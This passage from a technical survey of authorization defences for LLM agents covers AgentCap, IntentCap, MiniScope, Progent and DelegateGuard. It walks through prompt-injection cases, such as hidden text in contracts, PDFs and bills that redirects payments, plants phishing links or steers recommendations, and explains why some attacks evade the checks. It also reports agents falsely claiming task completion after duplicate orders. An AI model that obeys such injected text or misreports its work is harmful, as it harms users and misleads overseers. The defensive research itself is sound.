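At that rate the agent needs 79 normal outcomes to get back to 0.8. If the banking policy runs with the default settings, a single refused call would leave the agent unable to use send_money, so the stranger's one-cent transfer could stop the friend from getting the €60. Under the defaults, a second refusal removes all the agent's write permissions, and a third puts it in a sandbox. The benchmark results show no widespread failure of this kind, though they pool banking with three other domains.

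### When the payee is only in the bill

Many people would rather not type an account number. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, for example, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a named file, and the payee appears only in that file. A policy author who marks the file as untrusted blocks the legitimate payment, but marking it as trusted lets anyone who can edit the file choose the payee.

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, measured how often this happens with a similar check on where arguments come from. In one test, a user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill from the supplier's website and pay it. ROPE refused the payment because the account number appeared only in the bill. Such refusals are safe, but they leave the user's task unfinished. In the tests without attacks, ROPE denied a call in 96 of the tasks that failed, and 83 of those involved a legitimate value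 that the agent could find only in text an attacker might have written.

A provenance check also can't ensure that the agent picks the right trusted value. Ma and colleagues note that an injection may still steer an agent from one accepted value to another. With AgentCap, if the user's request mentioned both the friend and a landlord, either account would pass the check. The check would still prevent a payment to the attacker's own account, but the money could go to the wrong person.

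### Permissions an agent may not combine

A policy author can also sort permissions into groups and forbid an agent from holding permissions from two given groups in the same session. The obvious use is to separate access to sensitive data from communication with the outside world, because stealing data usually takes both. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested the two steps separately. An agent based on GPT-4 followed an injected instruction to fetch private data in about a third of cases. When it did, it sent the data to the attacker 97.7% of the time. A rule that blocks the second step could therefore prevent a lot of harm.

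It would also block useful work. Summarising a contract for Alice requires the agent to read something confidential and send an email, so forbidding that combination would rule out the task. An author who allows the combination has to rely on the check on the recipient.

The rule compares permissions, but an agent can still have data after the permission to read it expires. When AgentCap checks prerequisites, it counts only tokens that are still valid. If it does the same for forbidden combinations, an agent could read a customer's file, wait for the token to expire, and then get permission to send email while the file is still in the text the model sees. FIDES and CaMeL address this by tracking the data itself.

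Groups and prerequisites can interact in ways the policy's author didn't intend, so AgentCap includes an analyser that examines a policy before anyone uses it. It checks every pair of permissions for any that would let an agent both read sensitive data and communicate externally. It also checks that each listed workflow is possible under the rules.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran the analyser on a customer-service policy with eight permissions, which make 28 pairs. Six pairs were forbidden, and none of the rest combined sensitive data with outside communication. But the analyser also found that no agent could delete a customer, because the permission to do so required a second permission that the rules forbade combining with it. They fixed a similar mistake in the banking policy, which has 11 permissions and 55 pairs. After the fix, the analyser found no route for leaking data and confirmed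 that all six banking workflows could run. The analyser relies on the policy author's descriptions, so it will miss a leak if nobody has recorded that a tool can send data out.

### Results on AgentDojo and InjecAgent

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, with and without AgentCap. On AgentDojo, they ran all 97 legitimate tasks and 949 attacked cases. *SecOPD* (2026), which used a nearly identical version of the benchmark, lists 560 attacked cases in the office workspace, 144 in banking, 140 in travel and 105 in Slack. AgentDojo originally had 629 attacked cases, and all the added ones are in the workspace.

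InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked cases, which pair 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions. Thirty instructions tell the agent to do direct harm, such as unlocking a front door, and the other 32 tell it to steal data. Each case starts just after the agent receives the attacker's text, so it tests the agent's reaction but not its ability to plan a task.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without → with AgentCap | Utility under attack, without → with | Change in utility with no attack |
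|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% | −5.9 points |

AgentCap greatly reduces attack success, with little loss of utility on AgentDojo. With AgentCap and no attack, the GPT-4o agent completed three fewer of the 97 tasks and the GPT-5.4 agent seven fewer. The loss looks larger on InjecAgent but is harder to interpret. InjecAgent has no measure of utility, so Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built their own 51 clean cases from its 17 user requests.

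They ran each condition only once, so a difference of three tasks could easily be chance. Even if the 949 cases were independent, seeing no successful attacks would be consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 0.3%. The uncertainty is greater because the cases reuse the same 35 attacker goals.

The protected and unprotected agents faced the same attacks, so nobody had adapted the attacks to AgentCap. Other defences have done well on such tests and then failed against adapted attacks. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, used a language model to rewrite tool outputs without the suspicious parts, and this simple filter also reduced the attack success rate to 0% on AgentDojo. When they attacked it in three stages, ending with a model that kept refining its injections, 30% of the attacks in the Slack setting succeeded. Ma, Li and colleagues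 (2026), in *AutoDojo*, found that tests with fixed attacks often overstate protection, although defences that restrict tool calls tended to hold up better than filters.

AgentCap should hold up better too, because an attacker can't get a new account number into the user's request by rewording an injection. Rewording might still help an attacker exploit an argument the policy doesn't protect, and an adaptive test would measure how often that works.

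Five smaller tests examined the mechanisms one at a time. In one, AgentCap completed the legitimate workflow and blocked all three malicious calls. A simpler system that limited only how long a permission lasted and how many calls it allowed let eight calls through before reaching its call limit. This supports the earlier point that short-lived credentials do little against an attack in progress. AgentCap also rejected nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in another session. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao designed these scenarios themselves, so the results mostly confirm that the software works as intended.

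Speed is unlikely to be a problem. The median time was 66.9 microseconds to issue a token and 79.9 to verify one, or about 0.15 milliseconds together. A language model typically takes hundreds of milliseconds or more to respond. A refused call can add a much longer delay, because the model then has to process the refusal and try something else.

### Attacks that still succeed

With GPT-4o, about one attack in twenty on AgentDojo still succeeded, and about one in twelve on InjecAgent. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao sort these into three groups. In one, the attacker chose an argument that the policy didn't protect. In another, the policy protected the argument, but the attacker's value came through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. A better policy could prevent many of these attacks, but some arguments are hard to protect, such as the body of a message, which has to allow free text.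 In Ma and colleagues' tests of ROPE, 19 of the 51 successful attacks sent a phishing link to a colleague whom the user had asked the agent to message, so the recipient was correct.

The remaining group can't be fixed this way, because the harm is in the agent's reply to the user. The software displays the reply without a tool call, so the policy engine never receives a request it could refuse. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced FIDES, gives an example from AgentDojo's travel setting, where the injected text contains only an instruction to recommend a particular place as gorgeous and worth a visit. That attack accounted for 23 of ROPE's 51 failures.

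A hotel recommendation is fairly harmless, but the same kind of attack can do real damage. The hidden text in the contract could make the agent tell the user that the partner company has changed its bank details. The user would then send the money to the attacker, and the agent would have made no forbidden calls. The FIDES paper suggests basing an agent's replies only on trusted text, but that would rule out most summaries of other people's documents.

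The zero for GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo is partly due to the model itself. The 949 cases include the travel recommendation, which AgentCap cannot stop, so GPT-5.4 must have resisted it without AgentCap's help.

### The comparison with Progent

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran Progent on the same AgentDojo cases. Like AgentCap, Progent checks each tool call and its arguments with ordinary code, but it has a language model write the rules for each task. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 78.35% of tasks without attacks and 74.88% under attack when using AgentCap, compared with 68.04% and 59.64% when using Progent. They attribute the gap to Progent's generated rules, which often allowed only argument values the model had anticipated and so blocked legitimate calls.

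Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also report a lower attack success rate for AgentCap than for Progent, which would put Progent's rate above 5.09% with GPT-4o. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) measured only 1.0% with the same model, down from 39.9% without a defence. Differences in the test may explain much of the gap. Progent's released code disables two of the travel attacks, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao restored. Those two attacks account for 40 of the 949 cases and would raise Progent's rate by about four percentage points if all 40 succeeded.

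The utility comparison favors AgentCap, because the people who wrote its policies knew every legitimate task in advance, while Progent's model had to write rules for one request at a time. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao prepared a policy for each AgentDojo setting from the tool descriptions and the benchmark's list of user tasks, so they could make sure that it had a suitable intent and the right prerequisites for each task. They froze the policies before the tests and included no rules aimed at particular attack texts, so they didn't tune AgentCap to its results. But a bank deploying AgentCap would face requests that its policy author had never seen, and AgentCap's utility might well be closer to Progent's.

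Progent also ran without human help in its own main tests, which automatically approved every request to widen the rules. When Shi and colleagues had a person review the initial rules and each request to widen them, attack success fell to 0%. Only 6% of rule changes were requests to widen the rules, so the reviewer had few to consider during a task. It would be fairer to compare AgentCap's hand-written policies with this human-reviewed version.

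## IntentCap: working out what a task permits

The people who wrote AgentCap's policies knew every benchmark task beforehand. In ordinary use, a user states a goal and the agent works out the steps later. Zhou and Zhang note that the plan is often incomplete when the user gives the agent authority, because the agent may find a file or switch tools only after seeing earlier results. Someone still has to decide in advance which operations, files and recipients the task needs.

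Language models make mistakes in both directions when asked to decide what a task permits. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes a study in which frontier models left out permissions that a task's steps required and also granted permissions that were sensitive or that the agent never used. Telling the model to be stricter would presumably reduce the unwanted permissions but make it leave out more of the required ones.

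IntentCap, a design from September 2026, lets a model propose the authority for a task but limits which information can justify each part of the proposal.

### One source for each field

IntentCap issues leases, which are short-lived capabilities for a single operation. A lease specifies the operation, the object, the arguments, how many times the agent may use it, when it expires and how far the agent may delegate it. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, call each slot in the lease a field. Each field must get its value from exactly one of four sources:

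- User intent supplies the goal, the selected files or other objects, the authorised destinations and any approvals.
- Workflow instructions supply the procedure. They include system policies, manuals and Skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and scripts.
- Tool schemas describe what each tool accepts. They supply the form of the call and the scope of its credentials.
- The runtime environment supplies observed values, such as tool results and the contents of files.

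A tool's description therefore can't authorise a destination, and a Skill can't widen an approval. This is stricter than AgentCap's provenance check, which accepts a protected argument if it appears in any trusted source.

A labeller first classifies each input by where it arrived. User messages count as user intent and tool responses as runtime environment. An "intent issuer" then works out the most the user has authorised, using structured parts of the request such as selected files and named destinations. A language model, called the compiler, proposes a lease within that limit. The proposal may cover less than the user authorised, such as one of two destinations or fewer uses, but it can't add anything.

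Ordinary code makes the final decision through one function:

check_and_consume(e, lease, proofs, σ) → allow(σ′) or deny

Here, e is the proposed event, the proofs show where the values came from, and σ is the system's current state. If the checker allows the event, it updates the state to σ′, so the agent can't use a single-use lease again. The checker examines all the fields in one step, before the operation takes effect. Unlike AgentCap's token, the lease includes the call's arguments.

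Zheng and colleagues assume that an attacker can manipulate the compiler in any way. The trusted computing base contains the labeller, the intent issuer, the checker and the software that enforces leases, but no language model. Part of the lease-enforcing software restricts files, programs and network connections at the operating system level. This should help when an agent runs a script that doesn't go through the usual tools.

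### Two PDFs and one issue

In Zheng and colleagues' example, a user selects two PDFs and asks an agent to extract their tables, save them as spreadsheets and create one issue in the GitHub repository org/proj. Programmers share code on GitHub and use "issues" to track problems and requests. Hidden text in one of the PDFs tells the agent to create the issue in attacker/repo instead. A filter that blocks suspicious websites wouldn't help, because both repositories are on GitHub.

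The user's request supplies the two files and the repository name. A Skill describes how to extract, save and report the data, and the issue tool's schema defines the form of the call. The values in the tables come from the PDFs. The compiler proposes a lease that permits creating one issue and expires after its first use. It copies org/proj into the repository field and attaches a witness, which is a pointer to the name in the user's request. The checker follows the pointer, confirms the match and allows the call.

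Suppose the hidden text causes the compiler to propose attacker/repo. The proposal needs a witness in the user's request, but the name doesn't appear there. The PDF can't serve as the witness either, because it belongs to the runtime environment, and that source can't fill the repository field. The checker therefore denies the lease before the call runs. Rewording the hidden text makes no difference, because any name it suggests would still come from the PDF.

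The same rule catches honest mistakes. If the extraction Skill joins all the text from the PDFs into one string, the agent might mistake a table heading for the repository name. The heading would have no witness in the user's request, so the checker would deny that lease too.

The PDFs can still influence the body of the issue, because the user wants the agent to report what they contain. Hidden text in a PDF could therefore add a false figure or a phishing link to an issue in the correct repository. Field ownership also doesn't determine whether the contents are fit to publish. If org/proj is public and a table lists salaries, the issue could reveal them even though every field came from the right source.

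### What the replays measured

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from AgentDojo, InjecAgent and two other benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted none of the unsafe ones. To check that it didn't simply refuse everything, they also tested it on 3,813 legitimate reference actions modelled on one of those benchmarks, tau2-bench. IntentCap covered all of them and passed 2,554 of the 2,556 applicable correctness checks.

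Merging the four sources into a single trusted context made the checker accept 3,593 (94%) of the 3,823 events it should have denied. Merging only the runtime environment with the tool schemas let through 1,662 (43%), and the worst of the three two-source mergers let through 1,928 (50%).

This is good evidence that the separation matters for these events, but it doesn't establish how often real attacks depend on it. If merging the sources makes 94% of the forbidden events acceptable, then the source of a value was the only thing wrong with those events. A different set of attacks could give a very different figure.

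Two smaller tests compared IntentCap with other designs. The first used seven multi-step workflows that Zheng and colleagues wrote themselves. A rule language without field ownership wrongly accepted all seven, and a set of independent guards wrongly accepted five. For the second test, Zheng and colleagues labelled the correct scope of 24 leases by hand. IntentCap matched every label, while each alternative granted too much in some cases.

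The main results come from replays, in which the checker judges events taken from benchmarks. They aren't end-to-end attacks on a working agent, so they give no attack success rate or utility to compare with AgentCap's. Replays also can't show whether an agent would recover from a denial and finish the task. Zheng and colleagues leave for future work end-to-end attack success, the delay that enforcement adds, and adaptive attacks on the labelling and lease generation.

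The labeller seems a likely target for such attacks. If a user pastes the contract from the earlier example into the chat, its hidden text becomes part of a user message. The prototype does not let pasted documents fill fields that carry authority, but this works only if the labeller correctly identifies which part of the message is the document.

The witness rule also has a drawback. Zheng and colleagues call it conservative, because a lease can combine sources only in data fields or through selectors the user has authorised. One AgentDojo task, for example, is to pay a bill whose payee appears only in the file. The agent would presumably fail this task unless the user had authorised it to take the payee from that file.

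IntentCap also relies on structured selections, whereas people often type something like "send it to the usual people". In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues describe a system that works from the wording of the task. A request to pay Bob $100 is meant to implicitly authorise that one transfer and no other.

Ordinary wording makes it difficult to work out what a task permits. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) evaluates PAuth on tasks adapted from AgentDojo, but the task descriptions needed cleaning up first. It recommends that an agent look up any indirect references before submitting a task, to avoid interrupting the user for authorisation later. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that dividing a task into authorised pieces can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may request a broader piece than the user intended.

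### Finding the smallest set of scopes

Once the agent has a plan, it submits the tool calls it intends to make, and *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers them. It then prompts the user to approve any scopes the agent doesn't already have. *MiniScope* uses each service's public documentation to list the calls that each scope permits, and treats one scope as broader than another if it permits all the same calls and more. Scope names aren't a reliable guide to which is broader. In Outlook, for example, "Mail.Read" isn't a narrower version of "Mail.ReadWrite", despite its name.

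The calculation is an integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem:

minimise Σ cost(v) · xᵥ

The variable xᵥ is 1 if the system selects scope v and 0 otherwise, and cost(v) is the number of calls the scope permits. The selected scopes must cover every call in the plan.

Suppose a plan needs two calls. Scope A permits the first call and two others, scope B permits the second call and two others, and scope C permits both calls and two others. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately gives A and B, which permit six calls in total, while C alone permits only four. Such choices are common in practice. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 calls can be authorised in more than one way.

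In the December 2025 version of the paper, Zhu and colleagues also asked language models to choose the scopes. GPT-5 and two other proprietary models found the best answer in 70–83% of cases, and two open models in 20–34%. Newer models might do better, but MiniScope, which uses a solver instead, added only 1–6% to the agent's running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18–60% of requests required the user's confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

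The solver also found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised only read access, but its permissions covered 50 calls when 32 would have been enough, and let the agent change and delete messages.

Even the smallest set of scopes can be too broad for the task. Once the user has approved sending mail, MiniScope doesn't check who receives it, so the hidden text in the contract could still get the agent to send a copy to the stranger. Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that stay within the approved scopes. They could restrict recipients too, but worry that users would start approving such detailed requests without reading them.

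There may be no single smallest set, because two sets can each cover the plan without either containing the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the solver's best answer is unique. MiniScope chooses between such sets by counting calls, which treats reading a calendar and deleting it as equally serious, but Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute a different measure.

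### Letting a model write the rules

Rules about arguments can be much narrower than scopes, but someone has to write them for each task. Conseca has a model write them using only the user's request, the tools' documentation and information the developer has chosen to trust. The model is never given the body of an email or the contents of a file. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) gives the example of a user, Alice, who asks an agent to answer urgent work emails. The model writes a rule that allows messages only from Alice, to addresses at her company, with "urgent" in the subject line. It also forbids deleting email, since the task doesn't require it. Ordinary code then checks every action against these rules.

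In a test of 20 office tasks, each run five times, an agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. A fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion did about as well, at 12.2, but it didn't stop the agent from obeying an email that asked it to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one that told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. Tsai and Bagdasarian call these results preliminary.

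Conseca's protection against injection also makes it harder to write rules for some tasks. If a user says "do what my manager's email asks", the policy model has to choose which actions to allow without reading the email. Trusting more information would help, but it would also give attackers more ways to influence the policy. The prototype trusts file names, for example, so an attacker who could choose a file's name might be able to do this.

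Progent's rules can change as the agent learns more. Shi and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. At first, the agent is only allowed to search for that email. The list says to summarise recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so a model proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack. When the agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", the model restricts posts to that name.

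Progent treats these changes differently. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules allow and A(P′) is the set under the proposed rules, Progent applies a change automatically only if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver, a program that can prove logical statements, checks whether a proposed change would allow any new calls, across all possible arguments. Restricting the Slack recipient passes, while permission to read mail needs approval because it adds calls. If an injected email led the model to propose sending the inbox to an attacker, the solver would identify that as an expansion too. The set of allowed calls therefore cannot grow without approval.

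IntentCap would treat the Slack name differently, because it comes from a tool's output and identifies a destination. Progent can accept the name because the earlier rule already allowed posts to anyone. Progent's approach is more flexible, but it gives the agent broader authority until the restriction takes effect.

On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. Progent's main tests approved every expansion automatically, so they measured how well the model wrote rules more than how much the solver's guarantee helped. On AgentDojo, the initial rules alone reduced attack success to 2.5%, close to the 1.0% achieved with later changes.

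### Matching a task to scopes by meaning

Another approach puts the decision in the authorization server, which already issues OAuth tokens. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a server that compares the meaning of an agent's task with the access the agent requests, then issues a token with only the scopes the task needs. This could stop an agent with a calendar task from getting access to mail, but the token would still have the limitations of OAuth scopes.

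*CAPMAS* (2026) tests a similar kind of matching. It trains a small model to place requests and tool descriptions in the same mathematical space, so that a request such as "Salary of Project Phoenix lead" ends up near the tool for searching project information. The best version retrieved exactly the right set of permissions about 91% of the time, took 17 milliseconds, and never selected more than 10 of the 3,176 available tools.

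These tests used synthetic tasks and only tools the model had seen during training. Training on every tool is realistic for a company with a fixed set of services, but adding a service would mean retraining the model, which took about 100 minutes on one graphics processor. The remaining 9% could cause trouble, since a missing permission stops the task and an extra one gives the agent authority it doesn't need. Similarity of meaning also doesn't establish what the user authorised. "Email the summary to Alice" and "email the summary to Bob" are similar and need the same scope, but the user has authorised a different recipient in each.

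### The minimum depends on the plan

Zhou and Zhang's objection to granting whatever a plan needs also applies to MiniScope. In the PDF example, an agent might extract the tables into accurate spreadsheets either with a script on the user's computer or by uploading both files to an online converter. The second plan needs permission to upload the files, so MiniScope could correctly calculate the minimum permissions for that plan and request nothing more from the user. The converter's operator would still receive two documents that didn't need to leave the computer.

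Their remedy is to look first for a good enough plan π whose required permissions fit within the current grant, A(π) ⊆ G. If G covers reading the two PDFs, saving spreadsheets and creating one issue, the local plan qualifies but the one that uploads doesn't. When several plans qualify, Zhou and Zhang would compare the access and disclosure each requires, its cost and the user effort involved. If none qualifies, the system can request a specific extension to the grant, offer a more limited result or ask the user to clarify the request.

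How much the condition restricts the agent depends on the grant. MiniScope lets users choose "Always allow", and a user who had chosen this for the converter would have a grant covering both plans. The agent would then have to prefer the local plan because it discloses less. The comparison is not always clear, since one plan may read a sensitive local file while another sends less sensitive data to an outside company. In such cases, Zhou and Zhang suggest keeping both plans and making the trade-off explicit.

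An agent may also need some access before it can tell which plans would work. For instance, it can't know whether a simple script will extract the tables until it has checked whether the PDFs contain text or scanned images. Zhou and Zhang propose authorising a limited exploration first and asking separately for anything more. This helps only if the agent then considers a good range of plans. If an injection made it overlook the local script, the upload could seem like the only option, and the request would look necessary to the user.

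According to Zhou and Zhang, *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes showing the planner the downside of granting each permission, so that it can take authority into account while planning. IntentCap applies the limit after the plan is formed. Its checker should deny a lease to upload the PDFs because the user never named the converter as a destination, but the agent would still have to come up with the local script itself.

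## DelegateGuard: passing authority to other agents and taking it back

An agent can hand part of its plan to another agent. Typically, an orchestrator talks to the user, splits up the task and gives each piece to a helper, which may run on a different model and have its own tools. In the contract example, the orchestrator might write the summary and leave the formatting to a helper. The helper has to read the text it formats, so the contract's hidden instruction can reach the helper too.

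Three things can then go wrong, according to Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*:

- The helper sends confidential clauses to a sink the user never approved.
- The helper creates a helper of its own and gives it access that neither of them should have. This is dangerous even before the second helper acts, because authority now exists that the user never granted.
- The user cancels the task, but the helper still has a working token and acts anyway.

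The last of these can happen without an attacker. In the others, hostile text can reach a helper through a tool's output, memory shared with other agents, or another agent's message. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) found that a single injection could compromise several agents in an orchestrator system and leak sensitive data despite access controls, even with frontier models.

### What a grant contains

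DelegateGuard is a reference monitor that checks tool calls, messages between agents, writes to shared memory and requests to create helpers. It keeps a table of capabilities. Each capability is an unforgeable identifier linked to a grant and, unless it is the first in its chain, to a parent capability. A grant has seven fields:

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

- h is the holder, the agent that may use the grant.
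- p is the purpose.
- L is the set of labels on data the holder may move.
- O is the set of operations, such as reading or transmitting.
- S is the set of sinks.
- d is the remaining depth, which limits how many further levels of helpers there can be.
- r is the revocation bit, which records whether the grant is still active.

A trusted component called the adapter issues the first grant, using a template for the type of task. Connectors, which link the agents to services such as mail, attach the labels. The prototype's grants have no expiry time, though a developer could add one.

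When an agent proposes an action, the monitor allows it only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The agent is the capability's holder.
2. The action's purpose is p or falls under p.
3. The operation is in O.
4. Every label on the data is in L.
5. The sink is in S.
6. The capability and all its ancestors are still active.

An agent can create a child grant, with fields marked c, from its own grant, with fields marked g, only if:

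p_c ≼ p_g, L_c ⊆ L_g, O_c ⊆ O_g, S_c ⊆ S_g and d_c < d_g

The symbol ≼ means "is the same as or falls under". The parent must also be active and have a depth above zero. Macaroons enforce this kind of restriction, called attenuation, with cryptography. DelegateGuard enforces it with a table lookup, so it can also take authority back by changing an entry.

The monitor compares every child with its parent before creating it and checks every action before allowing it. Every permitted action can therefore be traced through a chain of active grants back to the one the adapter issued. This guarantee covers only operations that go through the monitor, so it would not cover a network connection that a plug-in opened on its own.

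### The formatting helper

In Tran-Truong and colleagues' version of the contract task, the summary goes back to the user instead of to Alice. Suppose the orchestrator may create one level of helpers. The two grants are then:

| Field | Orchestrator | Formatting helper |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | contract.summarize | contract.summarize/format |
| Labels | contract.confidential | contract.confidential |
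| Operations | read, transform, transmit, delegate | transform, transmit |
| Sinks | reply to the user, internal | reply to the user |
| Remaining depth | 1 | 0 |

The helper's grant passes every test for a child of the orchestrator's grant. Its purpose falls under the orchestrator's, its labels are the same, its operations and sinks are subsets, and its depth is lower.

Now the helper, misled by the hidden text, proposes to send the contract's confidential clauses to an outside web address. The helper holds the capability, may transmit, and may handle confidential contract text, so the proposal meets every condition except the fifth. It fails that one because the web address isn't in S, so the monitor blocks the call. The helper might next try to create another helper that can reach the address, but it can't because its depth is zero. A greater depth wouldn't help, because the new grant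 would contain a sink that its parent lacks. The helper can still send the formatted summary to the user.

### Revoking a subtree

When the user cancels the task, the monitor revokes the orchestrator's capability and every capability derived from it. Helpers often wait in a queue, so a formatting helper might start work ten minutes after the cancellation. Its capability will no longer work, even if nobody told the helper to stop.

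Cutting off everything below a cancelled agent can go too far when agents share helpers. Suppose a scheduling agent and a billing agent both use the same specialist. If the scheduling agent withdraws its delegation, the specialist should still be able to work on billing. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define who should lose authority when someone withdraws a delegation e from a network of delegations G:

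reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {e})

Here reach(G) is the set of agents that can trace their authority back to a trusted starting point. An agent loses authority only if e was on every route back. Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input on LangGraph, and 13 of them had a helper with more than one parent. They repeated each combination 20 times, and in 320 cases their rule kept a shared helper working when subtree revocation would have disabled it.

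The system also has to process simultaneous withdrawals together. If the scheduling and billing agents both withdraw and the system calculates the effect of each withdrawal separately, it concludes each time that the specialist still has the other route. The specialist then keeps authority that nobody is giving it.

DelegateGuard allows each capability only one parent, so the specialist would need one capability from each agent. Revoking one would leave the other intact, provided the specialist's software used the right capability for each job.

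### What cancellation leaves running

Revocation can only stop actions that the monitor hasn't yet approved. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested what happens when a run is cancelled while a tool is already running. In all six agent frameworks tested, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, a tool could take effect after the software had reported the run as cancelled. In the Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran on a separate thread, which cancelling the run did not interrupt. The tests used small scripted workflows, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

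Authority can also survive at an outside service. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has put a message in a remote queue and made a reservation with a provider. The controlling software receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the agent's token and detects that the agent's process has exited, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and act on the reservation.

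Zhu and Wang propose that each service block new operations under the cancelled authority and account for every operation it accepted earlier. If a service can't provide evidence that it has done both, their system reports the result as indeterminate, and it never treats a timeout as proof that the work has stopped.

The effect of revocation depends on how far an operation has progressed. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking access to a source blocks future reads, but the workflow may already have copies that need their own controls. Stopping a submitted request requires help from the service handling it. Once Alice has received the summary, revocation can't recall it, and nothing can make up for the disclosure the way a refund can make up for a mistaken purchase.

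### Two helpers and one purchase

Remaining depth limits how long a chain of helpers can become, but not how many helpers one agent can create. The rules compare a child grant only with its parent, not its siblings. Two helpers can safely share permission to read a file, but a spending limit is different because each helper's use leaves less for the other.

In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user authorises an agent to buy one item, and the agent lets two helpers each buy one. Neither helper exceeds its own limit, but together they can buy two items. DelegateGuard has no field for quantities, so it can't express the limit. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao require that a child's call budget in AgentCap's delegation tokens not exceed its parent's. That rule alone wouldn't prevent the second purchase either, because each child's budget of one equals the parent's.

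*Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents tracking only their own spending can't protect a shared budget, however carefully each one checks. If the budget is 10, two agents can each spend 6 and exceed it without either seeing a problem. One solution is a central ledger that checks the total at every purchase. Another is to divide the budget into quotas beforehand, which lets agents work independently but prevents one from using what another has left over.

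*Concordat* (2026) describes software that subtracts each helper's quota from its parent's. An early version accepted negative quotas, so an agent could increase its own quota by giving a helper a negative one. The developers fixed this in the next version.

With a ledger, the system has to check the remaining amount and reserve it in one indivisible step, called an atomic reservation. Otherwise, both helpers might see that one purchase remains before either has reserved it, and both would go ahead. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) takes a similar approach to limits that pass down a chain of agents. The system updates the budget atomically before each action, and each new agent inherits the amount already spent.

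### Retries when the outcome is unknown

Suppose a helper reserves the one permitted purchase, sends the order and gets no reply. The order may have failed, may have gone through with only the reply lost, or may still be on its way. The system has to decide whether the helper can try again and whether anyone else can use the reserved purchase.

Releasing the reservation after a timeout is risky. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example with a limit of two payments, split between workers A and B:

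1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment, but the reply is lost.
3. The system assumes A has failed and returns A's share to the budget.
4. B spends that share.
5. A's original payment completes.

Three payments have gone through, although the user authorised two. Zhu and Wang would keep A's share reserved until the system has authenticated evidence of whether the payment happened. If no evidence arrives, the system can write off the share but not spend it again. This keeps payments within the user's limit, though Zhou and Zhang note that an allowance held indefinitely could block useful work.

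The helper could check whether the order went through before trying again, but this doesn't always work. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on simulated services with deliberate faults. When a request had succeeded and only the reply was lost, frontier models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked first. When the original request was still in transit, the check found nothing, and the models created duplicates in 56% of runs.

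Li proves that checking alone can't solve this without a known limit on how long a request can take. An agent can't tell a lost request from a delayed one. It must eventually retry a lost request to finish the task, so it will also retry a delayed one if the delay is long enough.

An idempotency key, which ScopeGate requires for some actions, prevents duplicates if the retry uses the same key as the original request. When Li made keys available for every write, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it when they retried. Agents also rarely noticed their mistakes, and reported that the task was complete in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate.

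Zhou and Zhang describe a harder case, in which an agent responds to a timeout by changing its plan. If it splits the order in two or switches to a different tool, the new requests may not share the original's key, in which case the service can't recognise them as a retry.

Even a correct key doesn't show whether the original order succeeded. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested a system that had a ledger and duplicate protection but didn't check unfinished operations after a crash. The system repeated no effects in 100 trials, but the outcome remained ambiguous in every one. Adding that check, called reconciliation, resolved all 100. Reconciliation is still needed after revocation, because cancelling the task blocks another attempt but the user may already have bought the item.

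### A leak the monitor cannot stop

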